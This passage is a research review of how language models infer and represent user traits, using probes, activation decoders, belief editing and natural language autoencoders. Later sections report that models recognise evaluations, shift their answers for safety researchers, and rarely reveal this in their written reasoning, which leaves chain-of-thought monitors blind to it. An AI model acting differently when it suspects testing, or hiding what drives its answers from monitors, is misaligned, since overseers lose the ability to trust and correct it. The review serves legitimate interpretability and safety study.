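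GPT-5 thus followed a weak cue to gender after declining to use an explicit statement of it. This is awkward for developers who rely on refusals as evidence of fairness, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 inferred the user's gender. The model may instead have linked the sport directly to the job. For example, a boxer of any gender may seem suited to physical work. The researchers chose sports by the gender that their probes assigned to each one, which doesn't separate the two explanations. They also could not probe or steer GPT-5, because its activations are not public.

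A direct link is less plausible when the only cue is a name. When GPT-OSS had only a first name in its memory and had to suggest a sport, it recommended dance and Zumba twice as often for female-sounding names as for male-sounding ones, and jiu-jitsu and powerlifting more than twice as often for male-sounding names. Gender is the only obvious connection between a name and powerlifting, but the model could have learned the association without representing the user's gender as a separate step.

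### How far this answers the floor objection

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not measure how well a classifier could do from wording alone, but for names and jobs it should be close to chance, because a word-counting classifier trained on sentences like "I'm a woman" learns nothing about nannies or people called Connor. The probe can rank names and jobs only because the model's activations for "I work as a nanny" resemble its activations for "I'm a woman". That resemblance comes from the model, so the study avoids the main weakness of the role-played conversations.

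It is less clear that the probe detects an estimate of the user. The word "nanny" has female associations whoever the nanny is, and even older systems that assigned each word a fixed list of numbers captured such associations. The probe might respond just as strongly to "my neighbor works as a nanny". The researchers checked that their probes could tell users from third parties when the message stated the traits, but in the tests of names and occupations, the cue always belonged to the user. Repeating those tests with the neighbor's job would show whether the model ties the association to the user.

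Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, also trained probes on plain introductions and tested them on indirect cues. They designed the study partly in response to the role-played data, in which stereotypes and traits always occur together. Their simulated users either stated a trait or said nothing about themselves, then asked about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, such as miso soup, the probe classified 98.8% of Gemma 2 9B's users as Asian, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the shares were 24.6% and zero. But before taking the activations, the team inserted a line like the one Chen and colleagues used ("I think the race of this user is"), so the probes measured estimates that the models were prompted to make.

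*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) has the same limitation. It traced how a model infers a user's demographics from a remark about lifting weights, but it did so by making the model fill in a Wikipedia-style profile of the user.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested this without asking the model about the user or training a probe. They wrote pairs of conversations that ended with the same request for five movies and differed only in whether the user dropped demographic cues, such as a mention of Kwanzaa. They then measured how much the activations at the end of the request differed between the two conversations. In the conditions where cues changed the recommendations most, larger differences in activations went with larger changes in the movies, with correlations of up to 0.87. Removing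 the difference in activations could suppress the change in movies. So cues affect the activations even when the model isn't asked about the user, and this affects the answer. The activations might still reflect only the topic, since a conversation about Kwanzaa might make films about Black culture more likely without any estimate of the user's race.

### Probes on real conversations

All the training conversations so far were synthetic, and probes often do worse on unfamiliar text. For example, *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested probes that predict how well learners write a language. On new collections of texts, their advantage over a simple baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with human graders. The probes had apparently learned the topics and languages of the original collections. Holmov, Huang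 and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure for user traits in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, where probes trained on explicit cues failed on natural conversations.

Training on real conversations avoids that mismatch. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used two collections, with about 34,500 conversations by some 2,700 people who had reported their own traits. These people were recruited for research, and many started from a set prompt. The probes read the activations of Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B at the last token, without asking the models about the user. No person appeared in both the training and the test data.

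The probes generally beat random and constant guesses in some of the later layers, but not by much. With two equally common groups, the best macro-F1 scores were around 70 out of 100, compared with about 50 for guessing. With all the groups included, the best scores were around 40. Chen and colleagues' control probes were right more than 90% of the time on role-played users. Real users aren't instructed to show their age or gender, which probably explains much of the difference.

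The probes did best on English proficiency, a trait that shows directly in the wording. The study has no baseline that predicts traits from the wording alone, so even these modest scores may reflect what users wrote rather than anything the models inferred about them.

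## Reading and editing a model's beliefs about its user

Most of the probes described so far were trained on labels that were true of the user, such as the gender a person gave in a survey. These labels are wrong for finding out what a model has inferred about a user. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for help choosing curtains, and the model's activations encode "probably a woman". A probe that reads this estimate perfectly will output "woman", which will be counted as an error in training. Training then pushes the probe toward any other evidence in the activations that the user is a man, even though any effect on the answers he gets would come from the mistaken estimate.

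Researchers often call such an estimate a belief. They mean that the model answers as if the user had a certain trait, not that it has convictions as a person does. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the nonprofit AI research lab Transluce, describes how to measure these beliefs and check whether a method has found them.

### Revealed belief and two tests

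Choi and colleagues use a model's answers to infer what it believes about its user, since a survey can record a user's true gender but not the model's belief about it. For example, if a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the dollar, a model that gives the rate for the euro has probably assumed that the user is French. The evidence is stronger if the model also answers "What is the capital?" with "Paris", and if it gives answers about Japan when the user mentions Tokyo's Shibuya Crossing instead.

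The trait that a model evidently assumes is its revealed belief. The team measures it in four steps:

1. They add a question to the conversation whose answer depends on the trait but doesn't name it. "Where can I renew my driver's license?" works for nationality, and "What should I wear to my friend's wedding?" for gender.
2. The model answers, usually several times.
3. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads each answer and gives a probability that it assumed each possible value of the trait. "None of the above" is also an option.
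4. They average these probabilities. The value with the highest average is the revealed belief.

If three answers about wedding clothes get probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 for "woman", the average is 0.7, so the revealed belief is "woman".

A method for reading beliefs from activations has to pass two tests. The first is consistency, which means its reading should match the belief revealed by the model's answers. The second is control, which means that if researchers change the activations so that the reading goes from "woman" to "man", the model should recommend suits instead of dresses. Consistency is not enough because the reading and the answers might depend separately on the same word in the conversation.

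Choi and colleagues accept that more than one reading could pass both tests, and that a model may have no single "true" representation of its user. They aim only to predict what the model will do.

### A decoder that answers questions about activations

A linear probe answers only the question it was trained on. Choi and colleagues used a decoder, which is a language model that receives another model's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary words. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, had introduced this technique for activations in general. To apply it to users, the Transluce team built a large synthetic dataset and trained decoders for two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Llama 3.1 70B:

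1. They listed 80 kinds of trait, such as marital status and how often someone exercises, each with 3 to 20 possible values.
2. They generated system prompts that reveal a value, and user questions that depend on it. In one pair, the system prompt says that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks, "How many calories should I be eating per day?"
3. They kept a pair only if Llama's revealed belief matched the intended value. The system prompt also had to make that value more likely than Llama assumed without it. Otherwise "American" would pass too easily, because Llama tends to assume that users are American.
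4. They recorded Llama's activations on the user's question alone. The question about calories doesn't mention exercise habits, so the decoder has to find what the earlier system prompt left behind in the activations.
5. They had stronger models write questions and answers about each case, and trained the decoder to give those answers. The decoder started as a copy of Llama. It receives the activations in place of a row of meaningless tokens, followed by a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?"

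The third step removed most of the data. Only 78,964 of 399,232 pairs (about one in five) passed for the 8B model, and about one in four passed for the 70B model. Some of the rejected pairs were badly written, but the low pass rate also suggests that a model can be told something about its user and then give an answer that shows no detectable sign of it.

### Near-perfect on stereotypes, 61% on real users

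The team also tested the decoders on traits left out of training and on two other datasets, SelfDescribe and PRISM. SelfDescribe contains synthetic first-person remarks that fit a stereotype, such as a user saying they can't start the day without a bowl of kimchi stew. PRISM contains real chatbot conversations from people who also filled in a survey. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes these people as generally young, white and educated, so they are not typical of all users.

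On SelfDescribe, even a decoder trained only on Pan and colleagues' general data, with no special examples about users, read the traits almost perfectly. Choi and colleagues don't report how accurately the traits could be guessed from the wording of these remarks alone, but that accuracy is probably high.

PRISM was much harder. The decoder for Llama 3.1 8B identified the user's true gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking Llama directly. The decoder matched Llama's revealed belief 73% of the time, so it predicted Llama's belief about the user's gender better than the user's true gender, as a method for reading beliefs should.

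Only PRISM could have shown this, because the team had filtered out of the two synthetic collections every case where Llama's revealed belief differed from the intended trait. On those collections, a decoder that reads Llama's belief would get the same score as one that reads the intended trait.

The 73% figure has its own weaknesses. If Llama believed most of these users were men, a decoder that always answered "man" would also match its beliefs most of the time. The decoder beat a linear probe, but the probe was trained to predict users' true gender rather than Llama's beliefs about it. The version that beat the probe had also been trained on questions about gender, though not on PRISM conversations.

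A deeper problem is that the decoder, as a copy of Llama, may be doing the inferring itself. The activations carry much of what the user wrote, so a decoder asked about the user's gender could make the same guess the original model would make, including the same mistakes, even if the original model had not yet guessed.

Revealed beliefs were also hard to measure on PRISM. When the team asked Llama to "write a story about me", the main character was almost always a woman, whatever the conversation had been about. They found only two requests that didn't strongly favor one gender: a Wikipedia-style profile of the user and an obituary. They kept only the conversations in which both requests produced the same gender. They found no suitable requests for other traits or for the 70B model. The 73% figure therefore covers only gender, in a small model, in conversations where its two answers agreed.

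For the 70B model, the team could compare the decoder's answers only with users' true gender. The decoder was right 47% of the time, about as often as if it had always named the same gender, assuming women and men were equally common. When asked directly, the model was right 26% of the time on an open question and 6% on a multiple-choice one. Guessing between women and men would score far higher than 6%, so the model probably chose something else, such as "non-binary", nearly every time. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable, but two models are too few to establish that, and heavier training to avoid the subject would produce the same result.

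### Changing the reading and the answers

For the control test, the team used the decoder to edit Llama's activations rather than read them. To change the user's inferred country from Switzerland to Lebanon, for example, they wrote ten questions and answers that placed the user in Lebanon. They calculated how to adjust the activations to make the decoder more likely to give those answers, and made 20 small adjustments. Then they put the altered activations back into Llama and let it reply.

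The outcome depended on which layers the decoder used. A version that used activations from a single middle layer and one that used activations from every layer were about equally good at reading traits. After the adjustments, both decoders' outputs matched the new trait, but Llama's answers changed reliably only with the version that used every layer. With the single-layer version, the adjustments had mostly changed the decoder's output rather than Llama's behavior, which shows that a method can pass the consistency test and fail the control test.

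The choice of training data also affected reading and control differently. The decoder trained on Pan and colleagues' general data was better than the specialized decoders at reading SelfDescribe but worse at controlling Llama's answers.

Choi and colleagues ran these tests on SelfDescribe, with at most ten remarks for each change from one value to another. For gender, they measured how likely Llama was to write the new gender in a profile they had begun. The evidence that the decoder follows mistaken beliefs comes from real users' conversations in PRISM. They did not try to control Llama's beliefs in those conversations, so the evidence that the decoder's readings can control answers comes only from stereotyped remarks.

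### Tracing a gender guess to individual neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* starts from the other end, with the answer. It traces a word that Llama 3.1 8B has produced back to the neurons responsible, where a neuron is a unit inside a layer that outputs one number. Each neuron gets a score:

score = activation × change in the output per unit of activation

If a neuron's activation is 2, and each extra unit would raise Llama's score for the word "Male" by 0.3, its contribution is 0.6. To make these contributions add up, the method replaces the model's more complicated steps with linear approximations that hold for the text in question. The neurons with the highest contributions, and the connections between them, form a circuit.

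In the case study on users, a user mentions a fact about themselves, such as lifting heavy weights at the gym, and asks for a Wikipedia-style profile. The researchers wrote the start of Llama's reply, up to the slot for gender, and Llama filled in "Male". They then compared the circuits for female, male and non-binary users. A neuron in layer 24, which an automatic labeling system associates with gender markers, scored higher in every "male" case than in any other (an AUC of 1.0). A neuron associated with LGBTQ+ identities distinguished the non-binary cases almost as well (0.999), though it may only have been responding to what those users wrote.

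The profile format limits what the case study can show, because a slot for gender requires Llama to name one. Llama might never compute a gender when the same user asks for a training plan. The paper calls its dataset "relatively contrived" for this reason. The circuit also mixes neurons that may infer the user's gender with neurons that handle the form. For example, one high-scoring neuron responds to the word "gender", which appears in the profile. The case study doesn't test the gender neurons by steering them, so their scores are estimates of influence.

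Llama's inferences about the user did not appear at a fixed token position, so probes like those in the previous section could miss them if they read only the last token of a message.

Choi and colleagues did steer neurons they found with this method, but for nationality rather than gender. They selected 14 neurons for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. As they turned up the France neurons, Llama became more likely to write "France" in the profile, and the decoder became more likely to report that Llama thought the user was French. The decoder wasn't trained on such edits, so this is better evidence than the adjustments calculated from the decoder itself. But the decoder may still have been making its own guess about the user, because turning up these neurons could make the whole message look more French to any reader.

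Later tools depend less on questions chosen in advance. *Predictive Concept Decoders* describes a system that compresses activations into a short list of concepts. A decoder then answers questions using only that list, which can reveal traits that a model has inferred about its user. Natural language autoencoders, described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, turn activations into free text.

### Belief Self-Distillation

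Holmov and colleagues wanted a single representation of the user that they could both read and edit. Their method, Belief Self-Distillation, uses two frozen copies of the same model. One, the teacher, reads the conversation. The other, the student, sees only a question about the user. Training produces a small set of numbers that carries the teacher's beliefs to the student:

1. The researchers show the model a conversation and ask multiple-choice questions about 13 traits, including gender, continent, income, mood and trust in AI. They vary the wording and the order of the options, then average the probabilities that the model gives to each option. The result is the target belief, *b*.
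2. Separately, the teacher reads the conversation with no question attached. The researchers take its activations, *h*, at the last token of one layer. A trainable matrix *A* compresses these 4,096 numbers into a user vector of 128:

   v = A × h

3. The student gets a question such as "What is this user's gender?" but no conversation. A second trainable matrix, *B*, turns the user vector back into 4,096 numbers, and the researchers add these to the student's activations.
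4. The student answers, giving its own probabilities, *b̂*. Training adjusts *A* and *B* to bring them closer to the target.

The training loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(b ‖ b̂) = Σₖ bₖ × log(bₖ / b̂ₖ)

Suppose the target is 80% "man" and 20% "woman", and the student predicts 50% for each. The loss is 0.8 × log(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2 / 0.5) ≈ 0.19. It falls to 0 when the student's prediction matches the target. The student isn't given the conversation, so all its information about this particular user comes from the 128 numbers.

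The team trained the method on about 50,000 texts and tested it on 7,000 more. Slightly under half came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The rest were adversarial prompts, which they added because hostile or deceptive users are rare in ordinary chats.

The table gives reading and flip rate for each model. Reading is the macro-F1 of linear probes that predict the model's multiple-choice answers from either the user vector or the full activations. Probes on random vectors scored 0.32. The flip rate is the share of answers that changed to the value the researchers steered the model toward, such as from "male" to "female".

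| Model | Reading, user vector | Reading, full activations | Flip rate, user vector | Flip rate, full activations | Flip rate, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 0.70 | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.68 | 0.72 | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.66 | 0.70 | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The user vector keeps nearly all the information that a linear probe can extract, in a thirty-second of the space. The teacher's activations come from the end of the conversation, before any question, so they are relevant to the third claim. They don't settle it, because they could contain only the cues that the model uses to work out an answer when asked. Holmov and colleagues also don't test how well word counts alone would predict the model's answers.

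Their target is also narrower than a revealed belief in Choi and colleagues' sense, because it comes from asking about the trait directly. The answers varied somewhat with the wording of the question. On average, only 72% to 78% of the versions of a question produced the most common answer.

### Probes trained on stated traits

Holmov and colleagues used their conversations to test the common practice of training probes on explicit cues. They put statements such as "I don't have much money" in front of ordinary requests and trained linear probes to detect the stated trait. On new messages of the same kind, the probes scored 0.98 to 0.99. On the collected conversations, they scored 0.43 for Llama, 0.39 for Qwen and 0.40 for OLMo, where random guessing would score about 0.34. Probes trained on the models' beliefs about those conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on the same test.

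Part of the drop may come from a change in what counted as correct. The first test used the trait the user had stated, while the second used the model's multiple-choice answer, which could be wrong about the user. The second group of probes also had the advantage of training on conversations like those in the test. Even so, 0.4 is far below the original 0.99. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes did carry over from stated traits to names and jobs, but the messages were short and built around a single cue, so those results are a poor guide to how such probes would do on a long conversation about a tax return.

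### Editing one trait without disturbing others

To edit a belief, Holmov and colleagues averaged the user vectors for conversations in which the model took the user for a man, did the same for women, and subtracted one average from the other. They then used the matrix *B* to add the difference to the model's activations. In Llama, this changed the targeted answer 78% of the time, far more often than a random change of the same size did. Replacing *B* with a random matrix made the edits less effective for 85 of the 86 pairs of values they tested in Llama, 71 in OLMo and 62 in Qwen.

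The results for the other two models are weaker. A random push changed 27% of Qwen's answers, so about half of its 51% could be the effect of any push, whatever its direction. Getting the model to place a user on another continent worked only 18% of the time in Qwen and 32% in OLMo.

These flip rates are for multiple-choice questions, the format that *A* and *B* were trained on. Holmov and colleagues also give examples of edits that change free text, but don't measure how often this happens. Lowering a user's apparent income leads to cheaper travel suggestions, and changing the user's apparent gender changes the protagonist of a story. They also edited beliefs about the user's intentions, which affect whether a model refuses a request.

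When the researchers changed one trait in Llama, its answers about the other 12 traits changed 37% of the time on average. This is probably because of how they found the directions. If the conversations that Llama attributes to men contain more programming questions and more signs of a high income, the difference between the averages for men and women also includes those things. An experimenter who changes "gender" this way and sees different career advice can't be sure that gender was the reason.

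Yan and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty when they removed the effect of demographic cues on recommendations. Removing a cue's signal from the activations often worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics, and it barely lowered the model's scores on general benchmarks. But whether they could remove one trait's influence and leave another's intact depended heavily on the model and the trait. When a conversation contained several cues, their signals in the activations were roughly additive but their effects on the recommendations were not, so the combined effect could not be predicted from the effect of each cue alone.

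### The default user

The user vectors for different conversations were very similar. Their average cosine similarity to the overall mean, where 1 means the same direction, was between 0.89 and 0.92. Holmov and colleagues treat the mean as the model's default user. In all three models, their probes classified this default user as a middle-income European man with no political leaning, a neutral mood and good intentions. Only the prediction of good intentions had high confidence (0.98).

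The researchers caution that this default probably reflects the conversations they used, which came from WildChat and so depend on who tends to use chatbots and how. The default still affects how to interpret a reading, because "male" may mean either that the model has picked up evidence about this user or that it has picked up none. To tell which, a reader needs to know how far the user vector has moved from the default.

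The models also represented users' differences from the default in similar ways. Holmov and colleagues found a rotation that aligned one model's user vectors with another's, then used it to transfer the first model's beliefs to the second in conversations where their beliefs differed. The second model's probes read the transferred vector as the first model's belief 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 30% for a random rotation. Some of this similarity may come from the method, since all three models had learned from the same conversations and the same 13 questions.

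The same model can default to a different user gender depending on the request. Llama 3.1 8B defaulted to a male user when Holmov and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions, but it nearly always wrote about a woman when Choi and colleagues asked it for a story about the user. A single stored belief about the user's gender would not easily produce both results. The model may instead combine cues from the conversation with assumptions that come from the task. If so, a belief measured with one kind of question may not predict the model's answers to another kind.

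## What is known about frontier models

Reading or editing a model's estimate of its user requires access to its activations. Researchers outside the AI companies have this access only for open models, and most of the ones they have studied are small. Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, are mostly closed, meaning outsiders can only send them text and get text back. Evidence about these models comes either from the companies, which can read the activations and choose what to publish, or from the models' behavior. Researchers can't tell from behavior, such as GPT-5's career advice, what the model computed to produce it.

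Frontier AI companies have published little on this subject. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the models' pre-release tests in more than 200 pages. It covers political even-handedness, social bias in question answering and analyses of the models' internals, but has no section on what the models infer about their users. The most direct evidence concerns an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

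### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how a team at Anthropic turned Claude's activations into readable text. A natural language autoencoder consists of two altered copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. It works in four steps:

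1. The researchers run the original model on a text and record its activations, *h*, at one token and one layer. For Claude, they chose a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. The verbalizer receives *h* in place of a word in a fixed prompt that asks for a description. It writes four or five short snippets of English, which the team calls an explanation.
3. The reconstructor sees only the explanation. From this text, it produces its own list of numbers, *ĥ*.
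4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between the two lists:

   error = Σᵢ (hᵢ − ĥᵢ)²

The reconstructor learns directly from the error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It generates explanations, and training makes the ones that led to accurate reconstructions more likely.

The team reports accuracy as the fraction of variance explained:

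fraction explained = 1 − (average error) / (average error of always guessing the mean activations)

If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's average error is 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders for Claude reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This measure doesn't require an explanation to be true, or even to be in English. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score went up. To prevent this, the team first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. They also penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from the style of these summaries.

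The decoder that Choi and colleagues used has to answer a question about the user, and the question could prompt it to guess. The verbalizer gets no such question, so if "Russian speaker" appears in an explanation, the researchers did not suggest it. The verbalizer also receives the activations for only one token, which may leave it less able to infer things about the user itself. But it is a full language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that it could still infer things that the original model had not.

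### Right about themes, wrong about details

The team tested the explanations on information they could check, including user traits such as gender and occupation that a reader could infer from the context. The explanations did reveal such traits, and their scores across five tests improved during training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Some gains were small. On a text classification test, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%, so the autoencoder could already do most of this task after learning from the summaries.

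Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests. The results therefore show that the activations carry information about a user's gender or job, but the activations may contain only the telltale words, from which the verbalizer infers the trait. Garg raised the same question about probes.

Explanations also contain many false claims about the text, which the team calls confabulations. The verbalizer's explanation of a prompt about a rabbit and a carrot included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as a quotation, though it wasn't in the prompt. Another explanation, of a passage about Korean historical records, included a specific source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens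 were more likely to be true. Anthropic's researchers therefore read explanations for their themes and put more weight on claims that recur.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the rate of confabulation in four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A separate language model split each explanation into individual claims and checked them against the original text. In another test, the same model had to classify the text from the explanation alone.

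| Model explained | Texts classified correctly | Claims the text contradicted or didn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

An explanation can be informative even if most of its claims are unsupported. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly indicated that the passage was about someone's real name, but gave three wrong names.

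These rates don't apply directly to Claude, for which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report only that the rate was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training. The rates also don't measure how often an explanation misdescribes the model's internal state. If a text mentions a husband and the explanation contains "female user", a strict judge would count that claim as unsupported, because the writer could be a man. But the model may have assumed the writer was a woman, and checking the explanation against the text can't settle whether it did.

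Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training measure itself because a wrong description can still contain enough information for the reconstructor to identify the activations. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "Russian user" whenever the activations encoded a mention of vodka. The reconstructor could learn to recover the activations from those words and score very well, even if the model had assumed nothing about the user. Lek and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and Turner that supports this concern. In that study, autoencoders that started from different training summaries reached similar reconstruction accuracy, although some of their explanations were less plausible than others.

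Steering can test whether an explanation is connected to the model's behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, and the model then rhymed with "rabbit". The team changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the new line rhymed with "mouse" or "house". This is good evidence that the explanation reflected a plan for the rhyme, but the team's steering experiments covered rhymes and rewards, not user traits.

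### English questions, Russian answers

Early versions of Opus 4.6, saved during training, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used explanations to find out why. The mention of vodka in one prompt doesn't appear to explain the Russian reply, because the explanations referred to Russian even at tokens before "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the team changed the drink to champagne. According to the explanations, the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, not English.

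The team then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. They counted how often the explanations for each part of the conversation named each language. The language the model eventually replied in appeared consistently, well before the switch, while counts for other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbalizer was not just mentioning languages at random.

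These references often came before any plausible cue in the prompt, so the team suspected a fault in the training data. They guessed that someone had translated prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, and they later found training examples that fit this description. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes these data as the cause.

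The fault would explain why the model learned to look for a user's first language. Suppose fine-tuning rewards a model for answering an English prompt in Russian. The prompt doesn't name the language, so the model can only predict it from traces of Russian in the translated English, such as its phrasing or subject matter. Examples like these would reward native-language identification.

This is the best available evidence that a frontier model can infer something about its user unasked and act on it. The verbalizer's explanations mentioned the user's first language early in the conversation, though nobody had asked about it, and the model replied in that language. The discovery of the faulty data also makes it unlikely that the verbalizer invented the connection.

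It is less clear whether the model had a belief about the user. The activations could have encoded a plan to answer in Russian, which is what the faulty examples taught. Šekrst and Geld make a similar point about an experiment in which the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation, and the model then chose odd numbers instead of even ones. The activations clearly affected the choice, but they might have encoded a belief, the task's instructions or a tendency to give a certain output. For the language switches, questions like the ones Choi and colleagues used would help distinguish these possibilities. A model that took the user for a Russian living in Russia should also give prices in rubles when it answers in English.

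The five conversations don't show how common such inferences are, because the team chose conversations with language switches. In other conversations, the model may have represented a foreign language and still answered in English. The five conversations also don't show that the model's guesses were accurate, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the cues as spurious.

The training fault also makes the case weaker evidence about ordinary behavior. Normal training examples pair English prompts with English answers, so they don't reward a model for working out what language the user "really" speaks. A model trained without the fault might never infer this, or might infer it without changing its answers. The faulty examples also gave the model no special reason to infer age or gender, so the case provides no evidence about them.

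### Is the user a tester?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did more to validate the explanations for another inference that models make without being asked, about whether a conversation is a safety test or benchmark rather than real use. This inference is partly about who is writing and why. According to Anthropic, explanations suggested that Opus 4.6 recognized the evaluation on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The figure for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai was under 1%. Across eleven evaluations, the measure fell or stayed the same when the team rewrote the prompts to look more like real requests. It also rose and fell as expected when they steered the model toward or away from recognizing a test.

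Šekrst and Geld reply that the activations might encode only that a prompt looks artificial or is formatted like a benchmark, since these features would change in the same way. Probes for user traits face the same problem. Still, these experiments show how researchers could test explanations about users. They could change the cues to a trait, keep the request the same, and see whether the explanations change.

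### When the user is a known AI researcher

*User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) studied behavior instead of activations. The researchers tested whether telling models who the user was changed answers that should not depend on the user's identity. Their main experiments used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which gives Claude the email address of a logged-in user. They added a memory file containing the user's name and their job or employer.

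The study used 280 identities, in four groups of 70:

- prominent people in AI, including 23 safety researchers
- invented people with ordinary names and the same employers
- celebrities from outside AI, such as actors and athletes
- invented members of the US public, who served as the baseline

Claude did four tasks, with about 100 items per task for each identity. It chose what to do in ethical dilemmas and estimated how likely it was to really act that way. It was given very hard exam questions and, without trying them, estimated its chances of solving them. It graded a chatbot's answers from 1 to 10. It also responded to borderline requests, such as how to create a convincing hoax for educational purposes. Another model, which did not know the user's identity, judged whether Claude refused these requests, gave real help or showed suspicion. The team used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the grading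 task and Sonnet 5 for the other three.

The average effects were small. For prominent people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident than for the baseline group that it would act as it had predicted, and 1.5 points less confident of solving the hard questions. It gave grades 0.11 points lower out of 10 and refused about as often. Invented people with the same employers produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so both the employer and the name seem to matter. Fame alone does not seem to be enough to cause the shifts, since the average for celebrities in a version of the dilemma task was within a quarter of a point of the baseline.

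Some individuals had much larger effects. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence in the dilemma task fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the average for ordinary users. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests with suspicion. Suspicion rose by 14 points for the linguist Emily Bender. The researchers stress that these shifts reflect what models have learned to associate with a name and are not evidence of the person's conduct or trustworthiness.

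When the team ranked all 280 identities by the size of their effects, safety researchers took eight of the top ten places. Repeating three of the tasks with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, produced similar average shifts. People in AI safety again took eight of the top ten places, but the individuals differed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI alignment, ranked first and Askell ranked 45th. A high rank does not prove that a model recognizes someone, because an invented person with an email address at the AI safety organization Redwood Research ranked second. That rank must come from the employer, the invented name or chance.

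The team also compared Askell with four invented ordinary users on 24 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and two Chinese developers. In the dilemma task, 22 models were less confident when the user was Askell, and 16 of these drops were statistically significant. In one version of the grading task, 21 models gave lower grades when the user was Askell, and 13 of these drops were significant. In the other version, 22 models did so, with 12 significant drops. No model shifted significantly in the opposite direction. The shifts were not consistently larger or smaller in newer models.

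### Awareness that models rarely mention

The latest Claude and GPT models rarely mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, the text that many models produce before they answer. They did so in under 3% of cases, compared with 64% for GLM-4.6 and 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 in the runs with Askell. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. The newer models' behavior still shifted with the user's identity, so someone who monitored only their written reasoning would usually miss that influence.

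Part of the decline could be because companies sometimes disclose only a summary of a model's reasoning, which may omit a remark about the user. But such remarks also became less common in the GLM and DeepSeek models, where summaries are a less likely explanation. Models may also be getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is among its most capable models at this, and treats the result as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

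Claude responded to identity even without written reasoning. When Zhong and colleagues turned reasoning off, the average drop in confidence for prominent people in AI was still about 80% as large. Reasoning made more difference for 32 invented employees of leading AI labs, whom they described as people who test AI models for misaligned behavior. Confidence fell by an average of 3.8 points with reasoning on but only 1.7 with it off. For some of these invented employees, 48% of responses included reasoning about a possible test.

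Well-known names could also have an effect because the model infers that it might be in a test, since a safety researcher is more likely than an actor to be testing it. In the main runs, the available reasoning mentioned a possible test in only 1.5% of cases, but Opus 4.6 seems to recognize some tests without mentioning them, so this explanation can't be ruled out. If it is correct, the shifts reflect an inference about the situation as much as about the user.

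### Supplied identities and inferred traits

Zhong and colleagues supplied each user's identity in an email address, and usually also in a memory file, so their study doesn't test whether models infer anything from writing. It shows that information about a user can affect answers on tasks where it should be irrelevant. Frontier models can recognize some well-published authors from their prose, as Claude Fable 5.2 did with many of the conference reviews in Desai and colleagues' study, so the same effect might occur when such a person writes without giving a name.

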